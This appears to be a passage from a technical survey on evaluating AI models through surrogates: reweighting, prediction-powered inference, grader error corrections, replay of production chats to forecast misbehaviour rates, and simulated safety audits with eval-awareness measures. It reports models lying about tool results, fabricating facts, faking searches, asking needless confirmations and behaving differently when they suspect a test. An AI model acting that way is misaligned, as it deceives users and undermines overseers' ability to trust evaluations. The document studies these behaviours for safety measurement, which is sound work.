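In 2019, the same year Andreassen and Nachman introduced DCTR, Grover, Song and colleagues applied the odds formula to learned generative models in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*. One use was to estimate how much reward a new policy would earn, using only records of an older one. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, such as a robot's next movement. They trained a neural network on the older policy's records to predict the environment's next state from its current state and the action taken, and then ran the new policy inside that network. The network is the surrogate, and the real environment is the reference.

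Small prediction errors compound over a run. To correct them, Grover and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real transitions from predicted ones. Both kinds start from the same recorded state and action, so the odds estimate a conditional ratio and not a marginal one. The weight W of a run with T steps is the product of the weights of its transitions:

W = ŵ(s₀, a₀, s₁) × ŵ(s₁, a₁, s₂) × … × ŵ(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}, s_T),

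where s is a state and a is an action. The policy's own probabilities cancel, because the same policy chooses the actions in both environments. If run i earns a total reward R_i, the estimated value of the policy is

v̂ = Σ W_i R_i / Σ W_i.

They tested this on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that here served as the real environment. Each estimate is the average of 100 runs of 100 steps. The table shows rewards with standard errors.

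| Task | True reward | Learned simulator, unweighted | Learned simulator, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 36.7 | 100.4 ± 3.2 | 25.7 ± 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 241.7 | 204.0 ± 0.8 | 217.8 ± 4.0 |
| HumanoidStandup | 14,170 | 8,417 ± 28 | 9,372 ± 375 |

Grover and colleagues report that weighting reduced the root-mean-square error by 50.25% across the three tasks. Based on the averages in the table, the error fell by 83% for Swimmer, 37% for HalfCheetah and 17% for HumanoidStandup, which has the most state variables. The weighted estimate for HumanoidStandup was still a third too low, and its standard error was 13 times as large as before weighting, because products of 100 weights vary widely.

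Experiments with image generators by Grover and colleagues show why they divide by the sum of the weights. They compared generated images with real ones on 2,048 averages, each taken over the output of one unit in a neural network. For one generator, the typical error was 0.033 without weights, 0.136 with plain weights and 0.024 after dividing the weights by their sum. Plain weights also slightly increased the error for a second generator. Even with the division, the weighted scores for image quality differed from those of real images by more than the error bars. Grover and colleagues conclude that their method reduces bias but does not eliminate it.

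A classifier can also react to details that don't matter. One classifier gave a low weight to a reasonable-looking handwritten character, possibly because of a tiny stray speck. Simulated conversations probably contain many irrelevant details like this, which is another reason to use only a few features.

### Two uses for a small reference sample

Suppose a team has many automatically graded test conversations and a small sample of real ones. Let x be the input, such as a user's question, f(x) the automatic score for the answer, and Y the score a careful human would give it.

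The team can reweight the inputs. It estimates the density ratio w(x) between real and test inputs and computes a weighted average over the test cases:

estimate = Σ w(x_i) f(x_i) / Σ w(x_i).

This correction requires real inputs but no human scores. It gives the right answer if the test set covers every kind of real input and the automatic score for each kind is right on average. The second condition is hard to meet, because both the model's behaviour in the test and the grader have to be right.

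Alternatively, the team can measure the average error of the automatic scores and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this approach for predictions of any kind. With N automatic scores and n further cases that have both scores, the estimate is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x_j) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(x_i)).

Even an inaccurate grader does not bias the estimate. The average automatic score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels on average and leaves the mean of Y. This holds only if both sets of cases come from the same distribution and the team did not train or tune the grader on the human-scored cases. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

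A bad grader does cost precision. The 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 √( Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N ),

compared with 1.96 √(Var(Y)/n) for the human scores alone. When N is large, the method helps if the grader's errors vary less than the human scores do. In one application, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 189 human labels with the help of an image classifier and 449 without it. In all their applications, treating the predictions as true gave intervals that missed the correct value.

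*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses a version that multiplies every automatic score by a constant λ. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and at λ = 0 the automatic scores have no effect. With unlimited automatic scores, the best choice of λ reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times that of an estimate from the human scores alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of score. A grader with a correlation of 0.7 can therefore replace at most about half of the human scores.

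### A pass rate with two errors

A team tests an assistant on a set of questions that are 90% easy and 10% hard, while real users ask equal numbers of each. The assistant answers 95% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones correctly. With perfect grading, the raw score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%, but the pass rate on real users' questions is 77.5%.

The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for an easy question and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a hard one, and they bring the score to the correct 77.5%. The average squared weight is 2.78, so the effective sample size is 36% of the test set.

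Now suppose the automatic grader accepts half of the wrong answers to hard questions, so that it passes 80% of the hard answers instead of 60%. The raw score becomes 93.5% and the reweighted score 87.5%, which is still ten points too high. No input weights can bring the score down to 77.5%, because every mix of easy and hard questions gives an automatic score between 80% and 95%.

A human-graded sample of real answers can remove the error. The grader wrongly passes 10% of all answers in the real mix, so subtracting ten points from 87.5% gives a corrected score of 77.5%. As the table shows, the human-graded cases have to come from the same mix of answers as the scores they correct.

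| Automatic score | Source of the human-graded cases | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, 93.5% | Test questions | 91.5% |
| Raw, 93.5% | Real questions | 83.5% |
| Reweighted, 87.5% | Test questions, unweighted | 85.5% |
| Reweighted, 87.5% | Test questions, with weights 0.56 and 5 | 77.5% |
| Reweighted, 87.5% | Real questions | 77.5% |

The first row is correct for the test's own mix of questions, but not for the mix of interest. The fourth row follows Angelopoulos and colleagues' version of the method for covariate shift, which multiplies each measured error by the density ratio. Their guarantee assumes that the ratio is known.

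With 10,000 automatically graded test answers, 400 human-graded real answers and known weights, the 95% interval is about ±3.2 points. The 400 human grades alone would give ±4.1 points. Reaching ±3.2 with only human grades would take about 650, so the automatic grades replace about 250 human ones.

The same 400 grades also show whether the automatic grader could replace people. The 90% interval for its average error runs from about 7.5 to 12.5 points, so the grader fails an equivalence test with a tolerance of five points. The team can still use the corrected score, because the correction works even for a large error as long as the error has been measured.

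### Carrying a comparison from one subject to another

Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Random Walk*, reweighted inputs to compare language models on a new subject. They took 100 questions in each of five medical and biological subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They had GPT-4 pick the better answer 100 times per question for every pair among five models, from Alpaca to GPT-4o. They tried to predict the results for one subject from the results for another.

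To do this, they turned each question into an embedding of 256 numbers, reduced the embedding to six numbers, and estimated the density ratio between the two subjects with a method based on the relative density ratio. Their estimator also corrects for errors in the learned model of how well each system does on each question.

Clinical-knowledge questions gave noticeably different results from real college-medicine questions, but reweighting made the results nearly the same. The method failed to predict the results for medical genetics. Zhang and colleagues had expected this because a plot of the embeddings showed that the genetics questions were much less similar to the clinical ones.

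These results are one success and one failure, and they compare p-values for pairs of models, not scores with a tolerance. The theory assumes a known and bounded ratio, but the estimate relied on only 100 questions per subject, and repeating each comparison 100 times does not add questions. The failure may have occurred because too few clinical questions resembled the genetics ones, which more data might fix, or because the models' relative skill depends on something the six numbers leave out, which more data would not fix. GPT-4 judged the answers in every subject, so the test could not reveal a bias that GPT-4 has in all of them.

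### When the data are faulty

A recording error can also make inputs appear to shift. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which subscriptions to a music streaming service will lapse. The true outcomes arrive weeks later, so the operator must estimate the model's current performance from older data with known outcomes. The older data are the surrogate, and the current data are the reference.

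If users really listen less than before, reweighting works. The older data include inactive users, and counting them more heavily shows how the model performs on inactive users. But a database fault can produce a similar shift by replacing many users' listening counts with zero. These users are still active, and few of them will leave. Reweighting then gives too much weight to the inactive users in the older data, who left more often.

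Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of change. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which measures a classifier's performance on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimal transport, in the last column, assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not.

| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
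| Activity data lost for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was the best method when behaviour had really changed, but it was worse than doing nothing when data were missing. Leest and colleagues therefore handle the two changes separately. They first reproduce the fault in the older data, for example by deleting the same share of values, and then reweight using only variables that the fault did not affect. In tests with missing data on twelve public datasets, the average error in the F1 score was 0.048 when they assumed no change, 0.040 with reweighting alone and 0.026 with the combined method.

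For one dataset on loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller F1 error than the combined method. The faults were simulated, and most of the tests assumed that the operator had identified them correctly. In a twelve-week trial, the method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled.

AI evaluations could have the same problem, although this is an inference. If a search tool in the test environment often returns empty pages, the test conversations will differ from real ones, and weighting them by the users' questions will not correct the difference. The team would have to fix the tool or measure its effect separately.

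### Graders that err more on wrong answers

The average error that prediction-powered inference subtracts can change when the model under test improves. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, address this for graders that mark each answer as right or wrong. They describe the grader by its sensitivity q₁, the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity q₀, the share of wrong answers it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the expected automatic pass rate is

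p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

A grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity passes 60% of answers when 50% are correct, and 45% when 25% are correct. If the human grades come from an older model whose true pass rate is 25%, the grader overstates that model's pass rate by 20 points. Subtracting those 20 points from the new model's 60% gives 40%, but its true pass rate is 50%. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity recovers the true rate, since (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5.

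Lee and colleagues conclude that prediction-powered inference is biased under such shifts. The basic formula is, but Angelopoulos and colleagues had already proposed the same remedy for a change in the mix of outcomes and used it to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013.

The remedy assumes that the grader's error rates depend only on whether the answer is right. The pass-rate example breaks this assumption, because the grader catches all wrong answers to easy questions but only half of those to hard ones. Its specificity is 76% on the test questions and 56% on the real ones. Applying the test specificity to the reweighted score gives 83.7% instead of 77.5%. Lee and colleagues discuss letting the error rates depend on other features, such as answer length, but their main results don't include this.

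A test of the correction used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the grader, and the task was to estimate how often each of six models won. Human votes on a random 10% of the comparisons reduced the average bias to nearly zero. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they averaged 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to certify a score to within five points.

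The correction can be less precise than using the human grades alone. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for corrected automatic grades to be more precise than a plain average of the same number of human grades, even with unlimited automatic grading. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. A team with fresh human grades from the right distribution would have gotten a more precise estimate on Chatbot Arena by averaging them. The correction is more useful when the human grades are old and the model has changed since they were collected.

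*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that corrected scores and their intervals can become unstable with few human grades. It also warns against using one set of error rates for several models, because a grader may judge some models' answers more accurately than others'. Measuring the rates separately for each model avoids this problem, but the human-graded answers can still differ from those in the test, and the paper's diagnostics would not detect that difference.

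### Simulated robots and 60 real objects

Prediction-powered inference also works with a simulator in place of the grader. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used it to estimate how well a robot arm picks up and places objects. They tested a set of objects both on the real robot and in a simulation built to match it, then simulated many more objects. They corrected the average simulated score using the average difference between real and simulated scores on the objects tested both ways.

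To make the paired results agree, they used the same random seed for the real and simulated runs, and for each real starting position they averaged over 20 simulated positions within a 2 cm square. Each comparison below uses 60 real trials with simulated counterparts. For the single-task policy, each "trial" is an object's average score over five starting positions.

| Policy | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
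|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the single-task policy, adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula for the best λ implies that, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, simulation could reduce the number of real trials needed by up to 52% and 35%, respectively. Badithela and colleagues got a smaller reduction, probably because they fixed λ at 1 and used stricter intervals that are valid for any sample size.

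The last two rows cover the same policy and simulator, but the last row leaves out one starting position, which was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation. Much of the correlation of 0.59 therefore seems to come from the simulator's ability to tell this position from the other three. The simulator could not predict the smaller differences among those three. A simulator with a high correlation on a varied set of cases may save no real trials on a more uniform set.

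More simulation helps only up to a point. When Badithela and colleagues drew as many as 50,000 simulated trials by reusing objects, the interval barely shrank after about 5,000. The remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials.

Their guarantee also assumes that the real and the additional simulated objects come from the same distribution. The real objects were about 120 items, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional ones came from online collections of 3D models. Badithela and colleagues removed models with no counterpart among the real objects, but did not reweight the rest. They checked their intervals' coverage by comparing two versions of the simulation, whose results had a correlation of 0.97, so the check did not test this assumption. Density-ratio weights based on the objects' size and shape might correct the mismatch, if those features determine how hard an object is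 to grasp.

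## Replaying production conversations to forecast a model's behaviour

A company with a popular chatbot knows what its users ask, so it can test a new model on real inputs. OpenAI does this before a release to estimate how often the new model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues call this method deployment simulation, and they also checked its forecasts against how often models misbehaved after release.

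### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader check every reply for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
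5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real traffic.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

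They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine include inventing facts and lying about tool results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. If it makes the same mistakes on real and replayed replies, these mostly cancel when the two are compared, but the rates themselves still depend on its judgements rather than a careful human's.

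### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI also tests new models on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well replay and the challenging prompts predicted whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. In 13 cases across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

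Three of the five cases where the methods differ concern extremist content. The challenging prompts never produced any, so the forecast from them was no change, which counts as wrong. Replay was right all three times, but on very little evidence. With about 200,000 conversations per simulation, its rates of 0.7 to 1.9 per 100,000 amount to between one and three flagged replies. In the ten cases that don't concern extremism, replay was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before seeing the results.

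### Comparison with unchanged rates

A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. The table compares both forecasts for GPT-5.4 in six of the 20 categories. In "confirmation hacking", the model asks the user for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. In "calculator hacking", it uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search.

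| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replay would do better. They scored each forecast by its cross-entropy, the same loss used to train a classifier. Replay had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). This gives no evidence that replay was better overall, though a test on 20 categories has little power to detect a difference.

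The loss gives common behaviours more weight. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and this added more to the loss than the 21-fold error for calculator hacking because fabricated facts are about nine times as common. One category could therefore decide the comparison. In an earlier version of the analysis, a typing error put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and replay had the lower average loss (p = 0.20). Correcting the error accounts for almost all of the reversal of that result.

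Replay did better where rates changed a lot. It had a smaller error than the simple forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But choosing categories this way puts the simple forecast at a disadvantage, because it is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one. OpenAI couldn't have made this selection before the release, but it would have known where replay predicted a large change. Replay predicted a change from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), replay predicted a fall but the rate rose.

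Two other figures are less impressive than they seem. Across the three releases, the logarithms of forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, but assuming unchanged rates for GPT-5.4 also gives a median error of about 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the success in 12 of 13 cases (92%), but not the comparison with unchanged rates.

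Williams and colleagues first registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but they then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. In a second preregistered test, replay predicted the rates of disallowed content better than the challenging prompts did (p = 0.047). Because they corrected an error in that analysis after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

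In their third test, which is closer to certification, they checked whether GPT-5.4's real traffic contained a new kind of misbehaviour with a rate of at least 2.86 per 100,000. A behaviour that common would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The audit found none. The guarantee holds only if the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more. There is little evidence for this, because Williams and colleagues know of only one new kind of misbehaviour introduced by the three releases, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. Their audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release.

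### Errors from the openings and from the replay environment

A replay can go wrong because the conversation openings are out of date, or because the new model runs under different conditions from those in the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's rate on openings from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate on openings from its own traffic, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

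r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)].

The left side is the total error of the forecast. The first factor on the right is the error from the openings, since both of its rates use the same model and replay environment. The second factor is the error from the environment.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the real product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

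Density-ratio weights learned by comparing GPT-5.2's openings with GPT-5.4's could correct only the first factor, the error from the openings. For calculator hacking, perfect weights would have multiplied the forecast by at most 2.5, from 1.7 to about 4.3 per 100,000, while the real rate was 35.2. If the error from the openings had been in the other direction, the weights would have lowered the forecast and made it less accurate.

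These weights also require openings from the new model's traffic, which don't exist before release. The best substitute may be the old model's most recent traffic. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. They conclude that recent openings would probably have been better than the long periods they sampled, although changes to the system prompt (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of the weekly variation.

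Comparing replays of the old and new models can partly cancel the environment's error. If replay gives half the real rate for both models, the ratio between their replayed rates is still correct, and multiplying the old model's real rate by that ratio gives a corrected forecast. On the published rates for nine kinds of disallowed content, this correction would have reduced the typical error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4, compared with 1.6 for a forecast that rates would not change. The improvement is small, and the method fails if the environment affects the two models differently.

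OpenAI has since based its predictions on such comparisons. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, compares replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same traffic. To check the replay environment, OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5's replayed and real rates, which differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. Most of the differences for disallowed content were small enough to be chance, though rare categories could still contain real errors. Several of the differences for other misbehaviour were too large to be chance. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the replay software had changed too much in the meantime.

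The GPT-5.6 replays contained no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because replay missed about 95% of it for GPT-5.4. Although the software has improved since then, a check on GPT-5.6's real traffic would be better evidence.

### A discriminator for coding sessions

Replay is harder when the model acts as a coding agent. A single session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other systems. Those files and services may have since changed or disappeared, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

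The model that simulated the tools could use up to four kinds of information:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could return the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

GPT-5.4 served as a discriminator to measure realism. It was shown the opening of a session and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and was prompted to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time with the basic tool simulator and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of information. Random guessing would give 50%.

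The discriminator's success rate, 100% minus the win rate, cannot exceed the best classifier's AUC. The AUC ceiling therefore gives a minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between real and simulated continuations, averaged over the openings. This minimum is 0.52 for the basic simulator and only 0.005 for the full one, but the test gives no maximum.

The win rate can also be expected to be near 50% even if the sessions differ, because the simulator was tuned against a version of the discriminator used to test it, much like the generator in a GAN. Williams and colleagues used AI agents to revise the prompts over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the discriminator stronger. A discriminator that played no part in the tuning would be a fairer test.

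The other reason is that GPT-5.4 wrote the real continuations and GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories, so the distributions would have differed even with perfect tools, and a perfect discriminator would have detected the difference. GPT-5.5's writing might also have been more likely to be classified as real, which could have hidden flaws in the simulated tools.

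Replaying sessions with the same model that produced them avoids this problem. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour matched those in the real sessions roughly within the error bars. This compares the rates directly, but without a tolerance for how much they may differ, it does not show that the replay is accurate enough.

OpenAI has reported the win rate for several models. The GPT-5.5 system card gives it as 47.5%. The later figures come from the GPT-5.6 card and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

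| Published in 2026 | Discriminator | Simulated sessions win | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, GPT-5.5 card | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 0.03 |
| June, Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% | 0.005 |
| July, GPT-5.6 card | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 0.08 |
| September, GPT-6 Astra card | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% | 0.08 |

The minimum TVs don't account for sampling error. The lower win rates since July may mean that the newer discriminator detects more, as a stronger classifier did with the SuperCalo showers. But the models, sessions and simulator also changed, so the figures don't show which change was responsible.

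In the Astra replays, the grader found serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, a difference much too large to be chance. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so the gap between the original and replayed sessions does not show how much of the awareness the simulation caused. OpenAI considers the win rate more informative on this point, but the win rate measures whether a judge can tell a simulated session from a real one when shown both, not whether the model being tested becomes suspicious. On the tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

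None of these discriminators produced weights, because each picked one of two sessions without giving a calibrated probability, whose odds could be turned into a density ratio. Someone could apply the physicists' method directly by training a classifier to score single sessions, checking its calibration and reweighting the simulated sessions, but Williams and colleagues did not attempt this.

### What a guarantee through the discriminator would take

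The calculator error arose in ChatGPT traffic, and the discriminator test used coding sessions, so the error is not evidence against the test. But its size, 35.2 − 1.7 = 33.5 per 100,000, is a useful benchmark. Someone might want to use a discriminator to guarantee that no rate in a replay is off by that much.

Two rates can differ by as much as the TV, so the TV has to be below 0.000335. The best classifier's balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which would then be at most 50.017%. The tester therefore has to show that the accuracy is within 0.017 percentage points of 50%. With N test items, half of them real, a 95% interval extends about 1.96 × 0.5/√N on either side. Setting this equal to 0.0001675 gives

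N = (0.98/0.0001675)² ≈ 34 million.

This is almost 50 times the number of GPT-5.4 conversations in the study, and even more would be needed if the observed accuracy were above 50%. Most importantly, the guarantee holds only if the discriminator is the best possible one, and adding test items cannot show that it is.

Comparing the rates directly takes far less work but covers only one behaviour at a time. If the grader flags 35 in 100,000 replies on both sides, grading about 24,000 replies per side gives an interval of ±33.5 per 100,000 for the difference in rates.

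A tolerance of 33.5 per 100,000 would pass a forecast that was wrong by a factor of almost 20. Showing that two rates agree within a factor of two requires at least about 16 flagged replies in each sample. Each sample would then need about 45,000 replies if the rate is 35.2 per 100,000, and about 940,000 if it is 1.7.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the same method on public data by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat with each of three newer models. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models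 would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also ranked the five models within each category, which removes the advantage of knowing which categories are common. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so WildChat contains some information about how the models differ. Replaying WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one.

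WildChat did much worse on the six categories most related to tools and longer tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for eight categories that include all six, so they presumably calculated the two figures differently. Larger errors in these categories are still plausible, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

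Companies also rarely let external auditors read a model's private reasoning. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 2.5 when the grader had access to this reasoning and 3.1 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Input weights might help more here than in OpenAI's own replays, because WildChat and private conversations differ mainly in their openings. OpenAI could train a classifier to distinguish WildChat openings from private ones, then publish a weight for each public conversation. Auditors would get a more realistic mix without seeing private data directly. Nobody has published a test of this. Weighting could not add the long sessions with tools that WildChat lacks. If a few conversations received most of the weight, the effective sample size could also be too small to measure rare behaviours.

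### Rare failures and changing users

Williams and colleagues caution that errors as large as the one for calculator hacking limit how far anyone can rely on the forecasts. They generate only one new reply per conversation, so they cannot see how a user would react to the new model. Early trials with several replies did not noticeably improve the estimates. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, so it would miss more deception if future models reasoned less openly.

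New features, world events and seasons can change what people ask. Good results across several similar GPT-5 models are therefore weak evidence of how well replay would forecast a release that gives users something very different to do.

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

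Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky-looking openings more often, then weighting the results to correct for this. If a risky opening is 100 times as likely to be selected as an ordinary one, each failure it produces counts one hundredth as much. As with the filter for detector simulations, the testers know these weights exactly, so the estimate stays unbiased for the traffic they sample from. But if a failure occurs only when people use a feature the old model lacked, replaying old openings won't trigger it, however the testers choose their sample.

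## Simulated safety audits compared with real deployment transcripts

Replayed conversations contain only situations that users have already created. Safety researchers also want to know how a model would act in situations that are rare or haven't occurred yet, such as finding evidence of a crime in the files of the company using it. There are too many such situations for people to write and test by hand, so researchers increasingly have another language model invent them.

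### How an automated audit works

Anthropic released Petri, a widely used open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher starts with a "seed", a short instruction describing what to test. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario and simulates both the user and the tools for the model under test, called the target. If the target tries to read a file, for example, the auditor makes up the contents. A third model scores the target's behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, lists more than 170 ready-made seeds.

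Here the audit is the surrogate, and the target model's behaviour in real use is the reference. An audit is weaker evidence if the model identifies it as a test, because it may then behave differently. Williams and colleagues found that models mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from traditional alignment evaluations, compared with 0.018% of production traffic.

Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described a scenario as a trap or a safety test, but more often when it described the scenario as a puzzle or a harmless simulation. The first result fits the usual worry that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Both results are correlations and don't prove that the description changed the behaviour. If it did, the rate of misbehaviour in an audit could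 be higher or lower than the real rate.

### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use a "realism win rate" to measure how recognisable audits are. A language model reads one audit transcript and one real transcript and ranks them by realism. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it ranks the audit higher.

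The realism judge gets only a prompt and no labelled examples, so it relies on whatever it already associates with tests and may miss differences that a trained classifier would find.

Pairwise judgements could in principle still provide density-ratio weights. Suppose a judge sees transcripts x and y, one real and one simulated, and gives a calibrated probability that x is the real one. That probability is

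w(x) / (w(x) + w(y)),

so its odds are w(x)/w(y). Comparing every transcript with the same y would give all the weights up to a constant factor, which follows from the requirement that they average 1 over the surrogate. But the realism judge returns only a ranking.

A judge model's rankings also depend on the order of the transcripts and on whether it scores them individually or in pairs. *Measuring eval awareness* (Menon and Aranguri, 2026) compared ten audits with ten real conversations. Moving an audit from first to second place in the pair raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. Showing each pair in both orders balances this bias, but the paired results still differed from the individual scores. When the same judges scored transcripts one at a time, every real transcript scored at least as high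 as every audit, which implies a win rate of 0% for the audits. In pairs, the audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet and 4% to 7% with Opus.

### Unrealistic tasks and unrealistic environments

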